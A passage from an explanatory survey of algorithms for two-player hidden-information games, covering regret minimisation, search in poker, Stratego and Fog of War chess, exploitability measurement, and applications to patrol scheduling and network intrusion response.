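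In their tests, Delage and colleagues changed Matching Pennies so that matching on heads gives the defender 2 instead of 1, because the solver starts from uniform strategies and might otherwise have found the equilibrium by luck. Suppose the attacker's list for the two-step version contains "toss a fair coin" and "always choose tails". A defender who chooses heads with probability p gets 0.5p against the first and 1 − 2p against the second. The smaller of these payoffs is largest at p = 0.4, where both are 0.2. In the dual solution, the attacker tosses the coin with probability 0.8 and chooses tails with probability 0.2. This mixture is optimal, although neither strategy on the list is optimal alone. The attacker chooses heads 40 per cent of the time overall, and the defender expects 0.2 from choosing either heads or tails.

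Delage and colleagues compared the solver with two established methods. The *sequence-form linear program* describes the whole game tree exactly in a single program. CFR+ improves both players' strategies through repeated self-play. Each method could run for up to an hour on a laptop processor. The table gives the time each took to bring the error below 1 per cent of the range of possible payoffs, or the remaining error if it did not reach that threshold.

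| Game | Horizon | Sequence-form program | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 1 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| | 3 | 48 s | 30 min | 3.8% |
| | 4 | 14 min | no result | 4.8% |
| | 5 | no result | no result | 53.3% |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 1 s | 13 min | 4 min |
| | 4 | 13 s | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| | 5 | no result | no result | 10.7% |
| | 6 | no result | no result | 45.5% |

No game in the tests had more than four states, and the longest horizon was six steps. The sequence-form program was at least as fast as HSVI on every game that it finished. HSVI beat CFR+ on four of the smaller instances but usually fell behind as the horizon grew. Only HSVI returned a result for the longest versions of these two games, though an error of around 50 per cent is of little use to a defender. Its error on Recycling Robot was better, at 10.7 per cent. It achieved this by merging histories that are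 equivalent for the rest of the game, which works well because of that game's structure.

The tests used a distance rule twice as loose as the one Delage and colleagues had proved, so tighter bounds were available.

### Cheaper updates

Later work has focused on how much computation each update takes. In *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024) noted that improving a solution required a linear program with exponentially many potential constraints, and found an update that needs far fewer. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) applies point-based value iteration (PBVI), which updates the value function only at a sample of occupancy states.

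In *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, Escudie and colleagues split each simultaneous move into two stages. The planner chooses the defender's decision rule first and then the attacker's rule in response, although the real players still move at the same time. Choosing first does not disadvantage the defender, for the same reason that a defender can publish an equilibrium strategy without being worse off.

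Once the defender's rule is fixed, the attacker's best action after one history no longer depends on what it does after another. At the fourth step of Competitive Tiger, the attacker also has 4¹⁷²⁸ deterministic decision rules, but the planner can now make 1,728 separate choices among four actions. Escudie and colleagues show that this reduces the computational complexity of an update from exponential to polynomial, and they found that the resulting solver clearly outperformed earlier ones on standard test games.

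*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* keeps one strategy per player instead of building a value function for all occupancy states. It computes what each strategy guarantees against a best response, then looks for a better decision rule at the occupancy states that the two strategies reach. It blends the new rule into the old one instead of replacing it. Escudie and colleagues found this method competitive with PBVI, HSVI and CFR+ at short horizons and often better at longer ones. The proof of convergence requires exact updates and enough exploration of the game. Even with these improvements, the number of joint histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

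### Games with enough public information

Some games can be solved without joint histories because each player can calculate what the other believes. Horák and Bošanský (2019) defined one such class, *POSGs with public observations*. Each player may privately know part of the state, but it learns about the rest only from observations that both players receive, so the other player can reconstruct its belief. The value function depends on both players' beliefs, and is convex in the maximiser's belief and concave in the minimiser's. Horák and Bošanský closely approximated the values of discounted games with hundreds of states and no fixed horizon.

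The *common-information approach* of Nayyar, Başar and colleagues (2013) also covers some games in which the players make private observations. It divides each player's information into a part that both players have and a private part. For each player, one imagines a planner who sees only the common part and chooses a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information the player might have. Both planners know the same things, so they share one belief about the state and the private information, and one can solve their game backwards from the last step.

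For this to work, the shared belief must not depend on the players' strategies. In the network example, an attempt to compromise a component succeeds with probability 0.2. Suppose a report after each step reveals both sides' actions and how many components were compromised beforehand. If it shows three compromised components, a new attempt and no restoration by the operator, any reader can put the probability of a fourth compromised component at 0.2, whatever strategy the attacker follows. If the report leaves out the attempt, the probability is 0.2 times the chance that the attacker made one, so the shared belief again depends on the attacker's strategy.

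According to Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, the condition rules out signalling, because a player's actions cannot change the shared belief in a way that depends on that player's strategy. Later researchers allowed signalling, but then had to find strategies and beliefs that were consistent with each other. Guan and colleagues know of no comparable method for general games without the common-information structure.

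Some methods add public information to a game that lacks it by treating the players' strategies as announced, so that both players can compute a public belief. Escudie and colleagues object that the announcements change what each player knows, and that the resulting strategies can be highly exploitable in the original game.

### Estimating the opponent's estimate

*Linear-quadratic-Gaussian* games, where positions and speeds vary continuously, give a concrete example of nested beliefs. The next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' controls, plus Gaussian noise. The cost is quadratic, so doubling a distance or a thrust quadruples its contribution. Each player receives its own noisy measurement of the state.

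Without an opponent, the standard solution to this problem uses a *Kalman filter* to keep a running estimate of the state. The best control is a fixed linear function of that estimate. If the state consists of n numbers, the controller also has to store n numbers.

Guan and colleagues add an opponent by letting the players take turns. A pursuer tries to minimise the cost, and an evader tries to maximise it.

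1. The evader does nothing, and the pursuer computes the standard solution, which stores n numbers.
2. The evader responds to this pursuer. The pursuer's actions depend on its estimate, so the evader has to estimate both the state and the pursuer's estimate, which takes 2n numbers.
3. The pursuer responds in turn by estimating the state and all 2n numbers that the evader stores, which takes 3n.

In round k, the pursuer stores (2k − 1)n numbers and the evader stores 2kn, so the controllers grow without limit.

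The main example is a pursuit between two spacecraft in low Earth orbit. The state has four numbers, two for relative position and two for relative velocity. The pursuer starts 100 metres behind the evader, and each craft has a noisy sensor for position but none for velocity. By round 11, the pursuer's controller stores 84 numbers and the evader's stores 88.

| Situation | Average cost to the pursuer |
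|---|---|
| Both see the state perfectly | 38.47 |
| Private measurements, evader does nothing | 97.40 |
| Private measurements, strategies after 1 round | 107.54 |
| Private measurements, strategies after 8 rounds | 104.52 |

The cost settled at 104.52. A single round already gives bounds on this number, because the evader can secure at least 97.40 by doing nothing and the pursuer's first strategy limits the evader to at most 107.54. Deeper reasoning lowers the pursuer's cost by about 3 units, whereas private, noisy measurements raise it by about 66.

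The value also changed little when convergence was slow. Guan and colleagues lowered the penalty on the evader's thrust almost to the point where the evader could drive the objective to infinity. The players then needed 40 rounds to converge instead of 11, but the value rose only to 105.24.

Their explanation is that the deeper layers of belief are hard to influence and have little effect on anything a player can measure. They checked this on 1,000 random systems that remain stable without control. A system's *Hankel singular values* measure how easily its parts can be both steered and observed. On average, more than 80 per cent of these values were below 0.0001.

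The evader can also jam the pursuer's sensor. This raised the cost only from 98.03 to 98.52 when the two craft were equally capable, and from 253.37 to 256.65 when the pursuer had weaker steering and a noisier sensor. These results depend on the model's penalty for jamming.

This evidence is all numerical and covers only linear strategies without randomisation. Guan and colleagues have no general proof that the rounds converge. When the rounds do converge, the result is an equilibrium within that class of strategies. They have also proved bounds on how well a few layers of belief approximate many, provided each round's equations meet certain conditions. A designer can therefore reasonably try two or three layers first, but should check that further rounds make no difference in the specific game.

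If both players receive the same measurement, they compute the same estimate, so neither has to estimate the other's, and a single filter of fixed size is enough. *Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game with Partial Observation* (Yu and Yue, 2025) constructs an equilibrium for this case in continuous time with a finite horizon. The players' strategies come from solving a Riccati equation (a matrix equation) and an ordinary differential equation.

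The players' controls still affect what they will observe, and the controls in turn depend on the observations. Because the game is linear, Yu and Yue can remove this circularity by subtracting the effect of the controls from the measurement. This leaves the signal that the players would have received if neither had acted. A player with private measurements cannot do this, because it does not know what its opponent measured and so cannot tell exactly what the opponent did.

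### How hard are these games in general?

Complexity theory sets worst-case limits that no improvement in solvers can remove, but particular games may still have fast solutions.

A POMDP is a POSG in which the opponent has no influence, so POSGs are at least as hard as POMDPs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any strategy in a finite POMDP reaches a given expected payoff, even if the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these.

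A second player with perfect recall makes the game harder, but a finite game with one defender and one attacker can still be solved in time exponential in the horizon. This is because the sequence-form program takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, and the tree grows exponentially with the horizon.

The problem can be harder still when two teams compete and each member acts on its own observations. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) examines how hard it is to decide whether one team has a strategy with a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. When the horizon is limited by the size of the game's description, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, a class that contains NEXP, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The result applies to a network whose defence agents cannot share their alerts,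 but not to a single defender who sees all of them.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some strategy has an expected payoff above a given threshold. This holds for total, average and discounted payoffs, and it carries over to POSGs. With discounting, one can still compute the value of a game to any desired accuracy by cutting the game off after enough steps. This doesn't make the question decidable, because when the exact value equals the threshold, no approximation is accurate enough to rule out that the value is slightly higher.

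None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard the logic problem 3-SAT is, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The undecidability result and the proof that the team problem has no polynomial-time algorithm need no unproved assumptions. Concluding that POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming that PSPACE contains problems without one. Most computer scientists believe this, and a faster 3-SAT algorithm that still takes more than polynomial time does not disprove it.

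## How do programs play hidden-information games too large to solve?

When both players are uncertain, the solvers that guarantee an ε-equilibrium can look only a few steps ahead. Popular games are far too large for them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁶⁰. In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of possible arrangements as more than 10³³. Programs now beat the best human players at both games. They learn from simulated play, search during the game, or do both.

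### Regret matching

A player's *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned by choosing it in every round so far, with the opponent's choices unchanged. In *regret matching*, which *CFR-p* (2023) credits to Hart and Mas-Colell, a player ignores actions with negative regret and chooses each of the others with probability proportional to its regret. If no regret is positive, the player can choose all actions with equal probability.

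Take the one-off inspection of two servers, but let catching the intruder on L be worth 2.

| | Intruder on L | Intruder on R |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect L** | 2 | 0 |
| **Inspect R** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, each player chooses L with probability 1/3, and the value is 2/3. Suppose neither player knows this and both use regret matching.

In the first round, both players choose by tossing a fair coin, so the defender expects 0.75. Always inspecting L would have earned 1 and always R 0.5, so the defender's regrets are 0.25 for L and −0.25 for R. The intruder's regrets are −0.25 for L and 0.25 for R. In the second round, the defender therefore inspects L, the intruder hides on R, and the defender gets 0. Inspecting R would have earned 1, so the defender's regret for R rises to 0.75. The intruder would have lost 2 by hiding on L, so its regret for L falls to −2.25.

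| Round | Defender's probability of L | Intruder's probability of L | Defender's regrets afterwards (L, R) | Intruder's regrets afterwards (L, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | −2.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5, 1 | −2, 0.25 |

Over the three rounds, the defender chooses L with an average probability of 0.583, and the intruder chooses L with an average probability of 0.167. The defender's average strategy guarantees 0.417, which is 0.25 below the game's value. The intruder's average strategy holds the defender to 0.833, which is 0.167 above the value. These two differences add up to 0.417, which equals the sum of the players' largest regrets, 1 and 0.25, divided by the number of rounds.

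The two sums always agree. Let R₁ and R₂ be the players' largest regrets after T rounds, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be their average strategies. When we add the regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. What remains is

R₁/T + R₂/T = max over a₁ of V(a₁, π̄₂) − min over a₂ of V(π̄₁, a₂)

The value of the game lies between the two terms on the right, so the exploitability of either average strategy is at most the sum on the left. If both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states the same result for games with many decision points.

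Regret matching makes the average regret shrink whatever the opponent does. According to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), the total regret after T rounds is at most Δ√(AT), where Δ is the range of payoffs and A is the number of actions. In the inspection game, the average regret is therefore at most 0.01 after 80,000 rounds.

The guarantee applies to the average strategies, and the strategies in individual rounds may never converge. From the fourth round to the ninth, the defender always inspects R, while the intruder switches from always hiding on R to always hiding on L. Even so, the sum of the average regrets falls to 0.34 by the end of the ninth round.

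### Regret at each decision point

Regret matching over complete plans is impractical in a game with many steps. In Competitive Tiger, each player has 4¹⁷²⁸ deterministic decision rules at the fourth step alone. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) instead keeps a regret for each action after each history, which takes 1,728 histories × 4 actions = 6,912 numbers at that step. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method.

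The regret for action a after history h is

R(h, a) = Σ [ q(h, a) − v(h) ]

where the sum runs over the rounds so far. Here v(h) is the *counterfactual value* of the history under the player's current strategy, and q(h, a) is the value if the player takes action a there instead. Both are expected payoffs multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to h if the player tried to get there. Suppose that probability is 0.1, the current strategy would earn 3 from that point on, and action a would earn 5. The regret then grows by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The player's own probability of reaching h does not count. Otherwise, a player who had once stopped going there would never find out that better play at h made it worth going.

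Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum, over all decision points, of the largest positive regret at each. The program can therefore run regret matching separately at each decision point, and the average strategies for the whole game still approach an equilibrium. To compute the average at a decision point, the program weights each round's strategy there by the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching that point in that round.

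Zinkevich and colleagues solved simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em with up to 10¹² states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. To simplify poker, researchers treat similar hands as identical. The equilibrium guarantee then applies only to the simplified game, and an opponent in the real game may be able to exploit the differences between the two games.

### Searching during play

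A chess program can analyse the current position without considering how the game reached it. Doing the same in a hidden-information game is unsafe. In the two-step version of Matching Pennies, the defender chooses first and wins if the two choices match. An attacker who analyses only the second step may settle on always choosing tails, and a defender who foresees this will win. Delage and colleagues call such a reply locally consistent, but it need not belong to any equilibrium of the whole game.

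Poker programs guard against this by carrying two kinds of information from one decision to the next. One is a *public belief*, the probability of each hand that each player might hold, based on the public cards, the bets and the strategies the program has computed. The other is a list of bounds on what the opponent could have obtained with each possible hand. When the program recomputes its strategy for the rest of the game, it looks for one that keeps the opponent's payoff with each possible hand within its bound, so that the opponent gains nothing from having steered play to this point.

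In Matching Pennies, the bounds are 0 for both heads and tails. If the attacker chooses heads with probability q, a defender who chose heads expects 2q − 1, and one who chose tails expects 1 − 2q. Both payoffs stay within their bounds only if q = 1/2. The bounds play the same role as the alpha-vector that a defender carries forward as a promise in a one-sided game.

DeepStack and Libratus used search of this kind to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in the late 2010s. DeepStack looked a few moves ahead and used a neural network to estimate each hand's value beyond that point. Libratus prepared a rough strategy for the whole game and refined it during play. ReBeL (2020) learned its estimates by playing against itself, and Student of Games (2023) used one algorithm for both poker and games without hidden information, such as chess and Go.

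This approach suits poker because a player can hold only 1,326 hands. Two players' hands form about 1.6 million combinations, which fit easily in a computer's memory. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) studies Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares to which their pieces can move. At some points in this game, a search that accounts for everything the players might believe about each other's beliefs would have to include 10¹⁸ positions.

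Their program, Obscuro, ignores most of them. It lists every position consistent with its observations, usually at most a million, and samples a few hundred. It then builds a small game around the sample, leaving out positions that matter only at deeper levels of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. A variant of CFR solves this small game while other parts of the program extend it where further analysis seems useful. Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, evaluates the positions where this analysis stops.

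The omitted positions may matter to the decision, so the method has no general guarantee, although Zhang and Sandholm say it is often sound in practice. Obscuro, which uses this method, scored 85 per cent in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 completed games against human players of varying strength.

### Learning by regularised self-play

A program can also prepare entirely by playing against itself. In a *policy-gradient* method, a neural network chooses the moves, and after each batch of games, training makes the moves that turned out well more likely. With hidden information, the two sides can keep adapting to each other in a cycle, like the defender and intruder in the later rounds of regret matching. CFR avoids the problem by averaging strategies, but averaging is awkward when each strategy is a large neural network.

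*Regularisation* calms the learning process by penalising strategies that stray too far from a reference strategy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe one such method, *magnetic mirror descent*. At each decision point, the new strategy π is the one that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term penalises distance from a reference strategy ρ, which may choose every action equally often. The third penalises large changes from the previous strategy. α and η set the strength of the two penalties.

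The penalty for leaving ρ also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the reference strategy for both players in the inspection game is a fair coin flip. With α = 1, the defender inspects L with probability 0.52 at equilibrium, and the exploitability is 0.19. With α = 0.1, the probability is 0.36 and the exploitability is 0.03. A designer can therefore begin with a large α, which keeps learning stable, and reduce it during training. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play comes close to such a regularised equilibrium at some point during training, though not necessarily at the end.

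DeepMind's DeepNash applied regularised self-play to Stratego in 2022, almost entirely without search. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues consider this weak evidence of its strength, because few strong players still used the site and the opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

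### The Stratego program Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000 to train and learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. Training began with strong regularisation and large changes to the strategy, and both decreased over time. When the researchers reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost its randomness, which often made it easy to exploit.

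Ataraxos also searches during play, although Stratego has far too many possible arrangements to maintain a public belief. A second neural network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. For each possible move, the program samples many arrangements from this network, plays each one forward for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results. It then makes one more regularised update to its strategy, for the current decision only, and draws its move from the updated strategy.

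The search depends on regularisation, a penalty for departing from the move network's strategy. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, the network alone rated 2,095 and the full search rated 2,218. Without the penalty, the search rated 1,733, well below the network alone, because it found moves that worked against the program's own play but failed against other opponents. The guesses about hidden pieces have a similar limitation, because they assume that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. Replacing them with guesses based on random play lowered the full search's rating only to 2,148.

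Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. He won one of the 20 games. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

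### Simpler training in a real-time game

Sokota and colleagues still needed careful regularisation and search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, achieved a similar result with a simpler method. Generals.io is a war game in which two players move armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the area around their territory. The agent trained only against its current self, received a reward only for winning or losing, and used a standard policy-gradient method with a bonus for randomness. It does not search. Over two months, it won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and ranked first in every weekly table.

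Straka and colleagues also found signs that the network had learned a belief about the enemy base's location without being programmed to form one. The network divides the map into 64 blocks, and one of its internal components points to the block where the base probably is. After the first contact with the enemy, but before the agent had seen the base, this component pointed to the correct block on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing. It is unclear whether the agent's decisions depend on this component.

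The deployed agent also benefited from averaging, as it used a running average of the network's parameters. Once training was under way, this version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. This differs from the averaging that makes CFR converge, because a network with averaged parameters does not in general play the average of the individual networks' strategies.

The table gives the results of the recent programs against the strongest human players they faced. Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side.

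| Program | Opponent | Wins, losses, draws | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro (Fog of War chess) | top-ranked player | 16, 4, 0 | none beyond Stockfish's; ran on consumer hardware |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | under $8,000 |
| Ataraxos (Barrage) | Niemeijer | 31, 14, 5 | trained separately |
| Generals.io agent | Mithraaaa | 189, 67, 0 | 4 graphics processors for 7 days |
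| Generals.io agent | shimatetsu | 32, 18, 0 | same agent |

### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

Exploitability measures how badly a strategy could do against its worst-case opponent, which can't be inferred from a match result against one opponent. Google DeepMind (2022) cited DeepNash's ranking on Gravon as evidence that the program was hard to exploit. This inference is risky. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock draws on average with an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, but loses every game to one who notices the pattern and plays paper.

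Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a tiny form of poker, with an ordinary policy-gradient method. They also computed a nearly perfect strategy with CFR+, which won 0.72 per game against the agent, but a best response would have won 2.39. Measured by the best response's winnings, the agent was slightly easier to exploit than one that chose its actions at random. Past winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition were also exploitable, even by an attacker that looked only one decision ahead.

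Rudolph and colleagues made the largest comparison of methods by exact exploitability. They wrote fast programs to compute best responses in five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which the players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared three general policy-gradient methods with four methods designed for hidden information. The latter included methods derived from CFR and from *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far.

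None of the four specialised methods beat the general ones, which performed about equally well. This fits the results from Stratego and Generals.io and undermines the common belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in such games. Older experiments may have used too little regularisation. But Rudolph and colleagues tested only one method of each specialised kind, tuned them within a limited range, and stopped each run after 10 million steps. Four of their five games are also very similar. All five are small enough for a form of CFR to compute a near-equilibrium directly, so they don't require a neural network.

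### Using a trained attacker

Measuring exploitability normally requires searching the entire game tree for a best response (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*). This is barely possible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em. For their largest network game, Hammar and Alpcan used *approximate exploitability*, which replaces the exact best response with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

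Let π̂₂ be the strategy that the attacker learns against the defender's strategy π₁. A true best response leaves the defender with no more than π̂₂ does, so

V* − V(π₁, π̂₂) ≤ V* − min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂)

The right-hand side is the defender's exploitability, so the measured loss on the left is a lower bound on it. If the attacker wins heavily, the defender is exploitable, but if the attacker wins nothing, the defender may be strong or the attacker may have learned badly. Since V* is often unknown, researchers usually train one attacker for each side and add their winnings, so that V* cancels.

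Timbers and colleagues tested such an attacker, which combined learning with search, on strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, it won 99 per cent of the possible amount against a player who acted at random, but only 69 per cent against one who always called. An older attacker with built-in poker knowledge won 65 per cent against the random player and 99 per cent against the caller, so each attacker missed about a third of the possible winnings against one of the two players.

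An attack can fail even when an agent has weaknesses. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a partly trained agent, but not the same agent after more training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker won no games at the start and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the attacker learned to beat an agent that easily defeated two established programs.

The evidence for the strongest new programs consists of match results. Niemeijer spent three weeks trying to beat a fixed opponent, which is stronger evidence than an ordinary tournament, but 20 games give one person little chance to find a rare weakness. Even the attacker that Timbers and colleagues built could not be used on Stratego without changes, because it has to list every possible hidden state with its exact probability. An attacker that learned only from the moves it saw would not need this list, and its winnings would still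 be a valid lower bound on exploitability, though probably a looser one.

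## What have these games contributed to patrols and network defence?

Researchers can test poker and Stratego programs over thousands of games, but an airport cannot test its patrols that way because real attacks are rare. Deployed security systems are also based on much simpler games than the POSG.

### Patrols at airports and ports

In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose the times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols. In 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston. Both programs solve commitment games like those Korzhyk and colleagues studied. These games end as soon as the attacker picks a target, so the defender gets no clues about an attack in progress and never has to revise a belief. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different preferences, and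 PROTECT allows for an attacker who does not always pick the best target.

The evidence that these programs help is indirect. Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that counting them cannot show whether a schedule works. PROTECT's developers instead compared its schedules with handmade ones and asked a team of mock attackers to assess the patrols. The results favoured PROTECT, but they cannot show how many attacks it prevented, if any.

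Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, point out that such games become more realistic if the defender can react to information about the attacker during play. That makes them partially observable stochastic games (POSGs), and researchers have solved patrolling games of this kind only in simulation. Hammar and Alpcan proved an error bound that applies to their patrolling game, but they tested the game with at most four targets.

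### When should a network operator intervene?

A network operator who blocks traffic at the first alert will often cut off customers needlessly, but waiting for certainty means acting too late. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, model this choice as a one-sided game. The game's three states are no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to leave.

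The defender has seven actions and must take them in a fixed order. The mildest is to revoke user certificates, and the last is to block all incoming traffic. At each 30-second step, the defender decides only whether to take the next action or wait. It sees only the number of security alerts, weighted by priority.

The defender loses reward for every step in which it lets an intrusion continue, and for every action it takes when there is no intrusion. It gains reward by acting during an intrusion. The stakes rise as it uses up its actions, so the penalty for a false alarm is seven times as large with the last action as with the first. Each action also makes it more likely that the intrusion will end.

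Hammar and Stadler prove that a defender can respond optimally to any fixed attacker strategy by taking its next action once its estimated probability of an ongoing intrusion reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as the defender uses up its actions, so blocking all traffic, which comes after revoking certificates, requires at least as high a probability.

A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the defender has one action left. It gains 1 by acting during an intrusion, loses 2 by acting when there is none, and loses 1 for each step in which it lets an intrusion continue. Acting has an expected payoff of

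b − 2(1 − b) = 3b − 2.

If this is the last step, waiting has an expected payoff of −b, so the defender should act once b reaches 1/2.

Now suppose that one more step remains, γ is 0.9, and no intrusion starts or ends in the meantime. The threshold then depends on what the next alerts will reveal:

- If they will reveal the truth, a defender who waits loses b now and expects to gain 0.9b at the next step. The payoff of waiting is −0.1b, and the threshold rises to 0.65.
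- If they will reveal nothing, a defender who waits at a low belief will wait again at the next step. The payoff is −b − 0.9b = −1.9b, and the threshold falls to 0.41.

The same reasoning works for longer games if the defender has one action left and the attacker's choices depend only on the state. The payoff of acting is then a straight line in b. The defender's best possible payoff is a convex curve that never goes below this line, so the two can meet only on a single interval. Acting is best when the defender is certain of an intrusion, so this interval runs from the threshold to b = 1.

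For the full game, Hammar and Stadler also assume that a higher alert count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. They checked this on measured alerts with about 72 million comparisons. Almost all of them agreed with the assumption, so it holds approximately in their network.

Acting when b, the defender's estimated probability of an intrusion, reaches a fixed threshold is a best response to a particular attacker, but it can be a poor equilibrium strategy. An attacker who sees the alerts can work out b and leave just before it reaches the threshold. Hammar and Stadler found strategies in which both players randomise. The defender is more likely to act as b rises, and the attacker is more likely to leave as the defender's probability of acting rises.

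### Learning the thresholds

Because of the threshold result, a program only has to learn seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker. Hammar and Stadler use a form of fictitious play. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It nudges all of one player's thresholds at random, simulates the game with these changes and with the opposite ones, and moves the thresholds in the direction that gave the better result. It repeats this until the player has a good response to the opponent's current strategy.
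2. It does the same for the other player.
3. It adds the new thresholds to each player's list. In the next round, each player draws its thresholds at random from its list.

The strategies settled after about 100 rounds, and their measured approximate exploitability fell to a low level, but this is not a proved bound. The defender acts only on the number of actions left and its belief, which it computes from an assumed attacker strategy. In the two-server game, a defender who relied on its belief alone could lose its guarantee.

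To make the simulation realistic, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network with 31 virtual devices. They ran emulated customers and real attack tools on it and recorded the alerts for 23,000 steps. They then used the copy to compare the learned strategy with simple rules, including one based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system.

| Defence | Average length of intrusion | Result |
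|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 steps | blocked the most attack traffic |
| Act once Snort has dropped 100 packets | 3 steps | blocked slightly less customer traffic than the learned strategy, but too little attack traffic |
| Act on any alert | almost 0 steps | usually used up all its actions before the attack began |

As the attacker learned, the reward fell for both simple rules and rose for the learned strategy. However, the attacker learned only when to start and when to leave. During an intrusion, it drew its commands at random from a fixed list. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategy on the real network that the copy represented.

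Even so, testing on an emulated network was an advance. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), researchers had previously checked response systems with optimality guarantees only by mathematical analysis or in simulation.

### Counting the compromised servers

A more detailed version of the game, used by Hammar and Alpcan, tracks how many servers the attacker controls and lets the operator restore everything at once. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, prove that threshold best responses exist in this game if there is only one server. The belief is then a single number, whereas with 64 servers it consists of 65 probabilities and there is no obvious single scale on which to place a threshold.

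In the game with one server, the defender's expected cost is highest when it believes there is a probability of about 0.35 that the server is compromised. In Hammar and Stadler's game, the defender does worst at about 0.25. Both values are below 0.5, where the defender is most uncertain. Hammar and Stadler attribute this to the attacker wanting the defender to be unsure, but not so suspicious that it acts before the attack can do damage.

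Hammar and colleagues also tested a defence on an emulated network of 64 servers, using a method that revises the defender's model during play. They compared it with two versions of Snort, one that blocked traffic causing high-priority alerts and let through more of the attack, and one that blocked traffic causing medium-priority alerts and cut off more customers. The new defence did well at both stopping the attack and keeping customers connected. But the attacker followed a fixed strategy of attacking at every step, so the result does not show how the defence would cope with an attacker who adapts to it.

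### Honeypots and compressed beliefs

A *honeypot* is a decoy that exposes intruders who touch it. Horák and colleagues study a game in which a defender moves one honeypot around a network while an attacker tries to reach a target machine. At each stage, the defender places the honeypot on a link between two machines, and the attacker simultaneously chooses a route to the target from any machine it already controls. Each link the attacker uses lowers its payoff.

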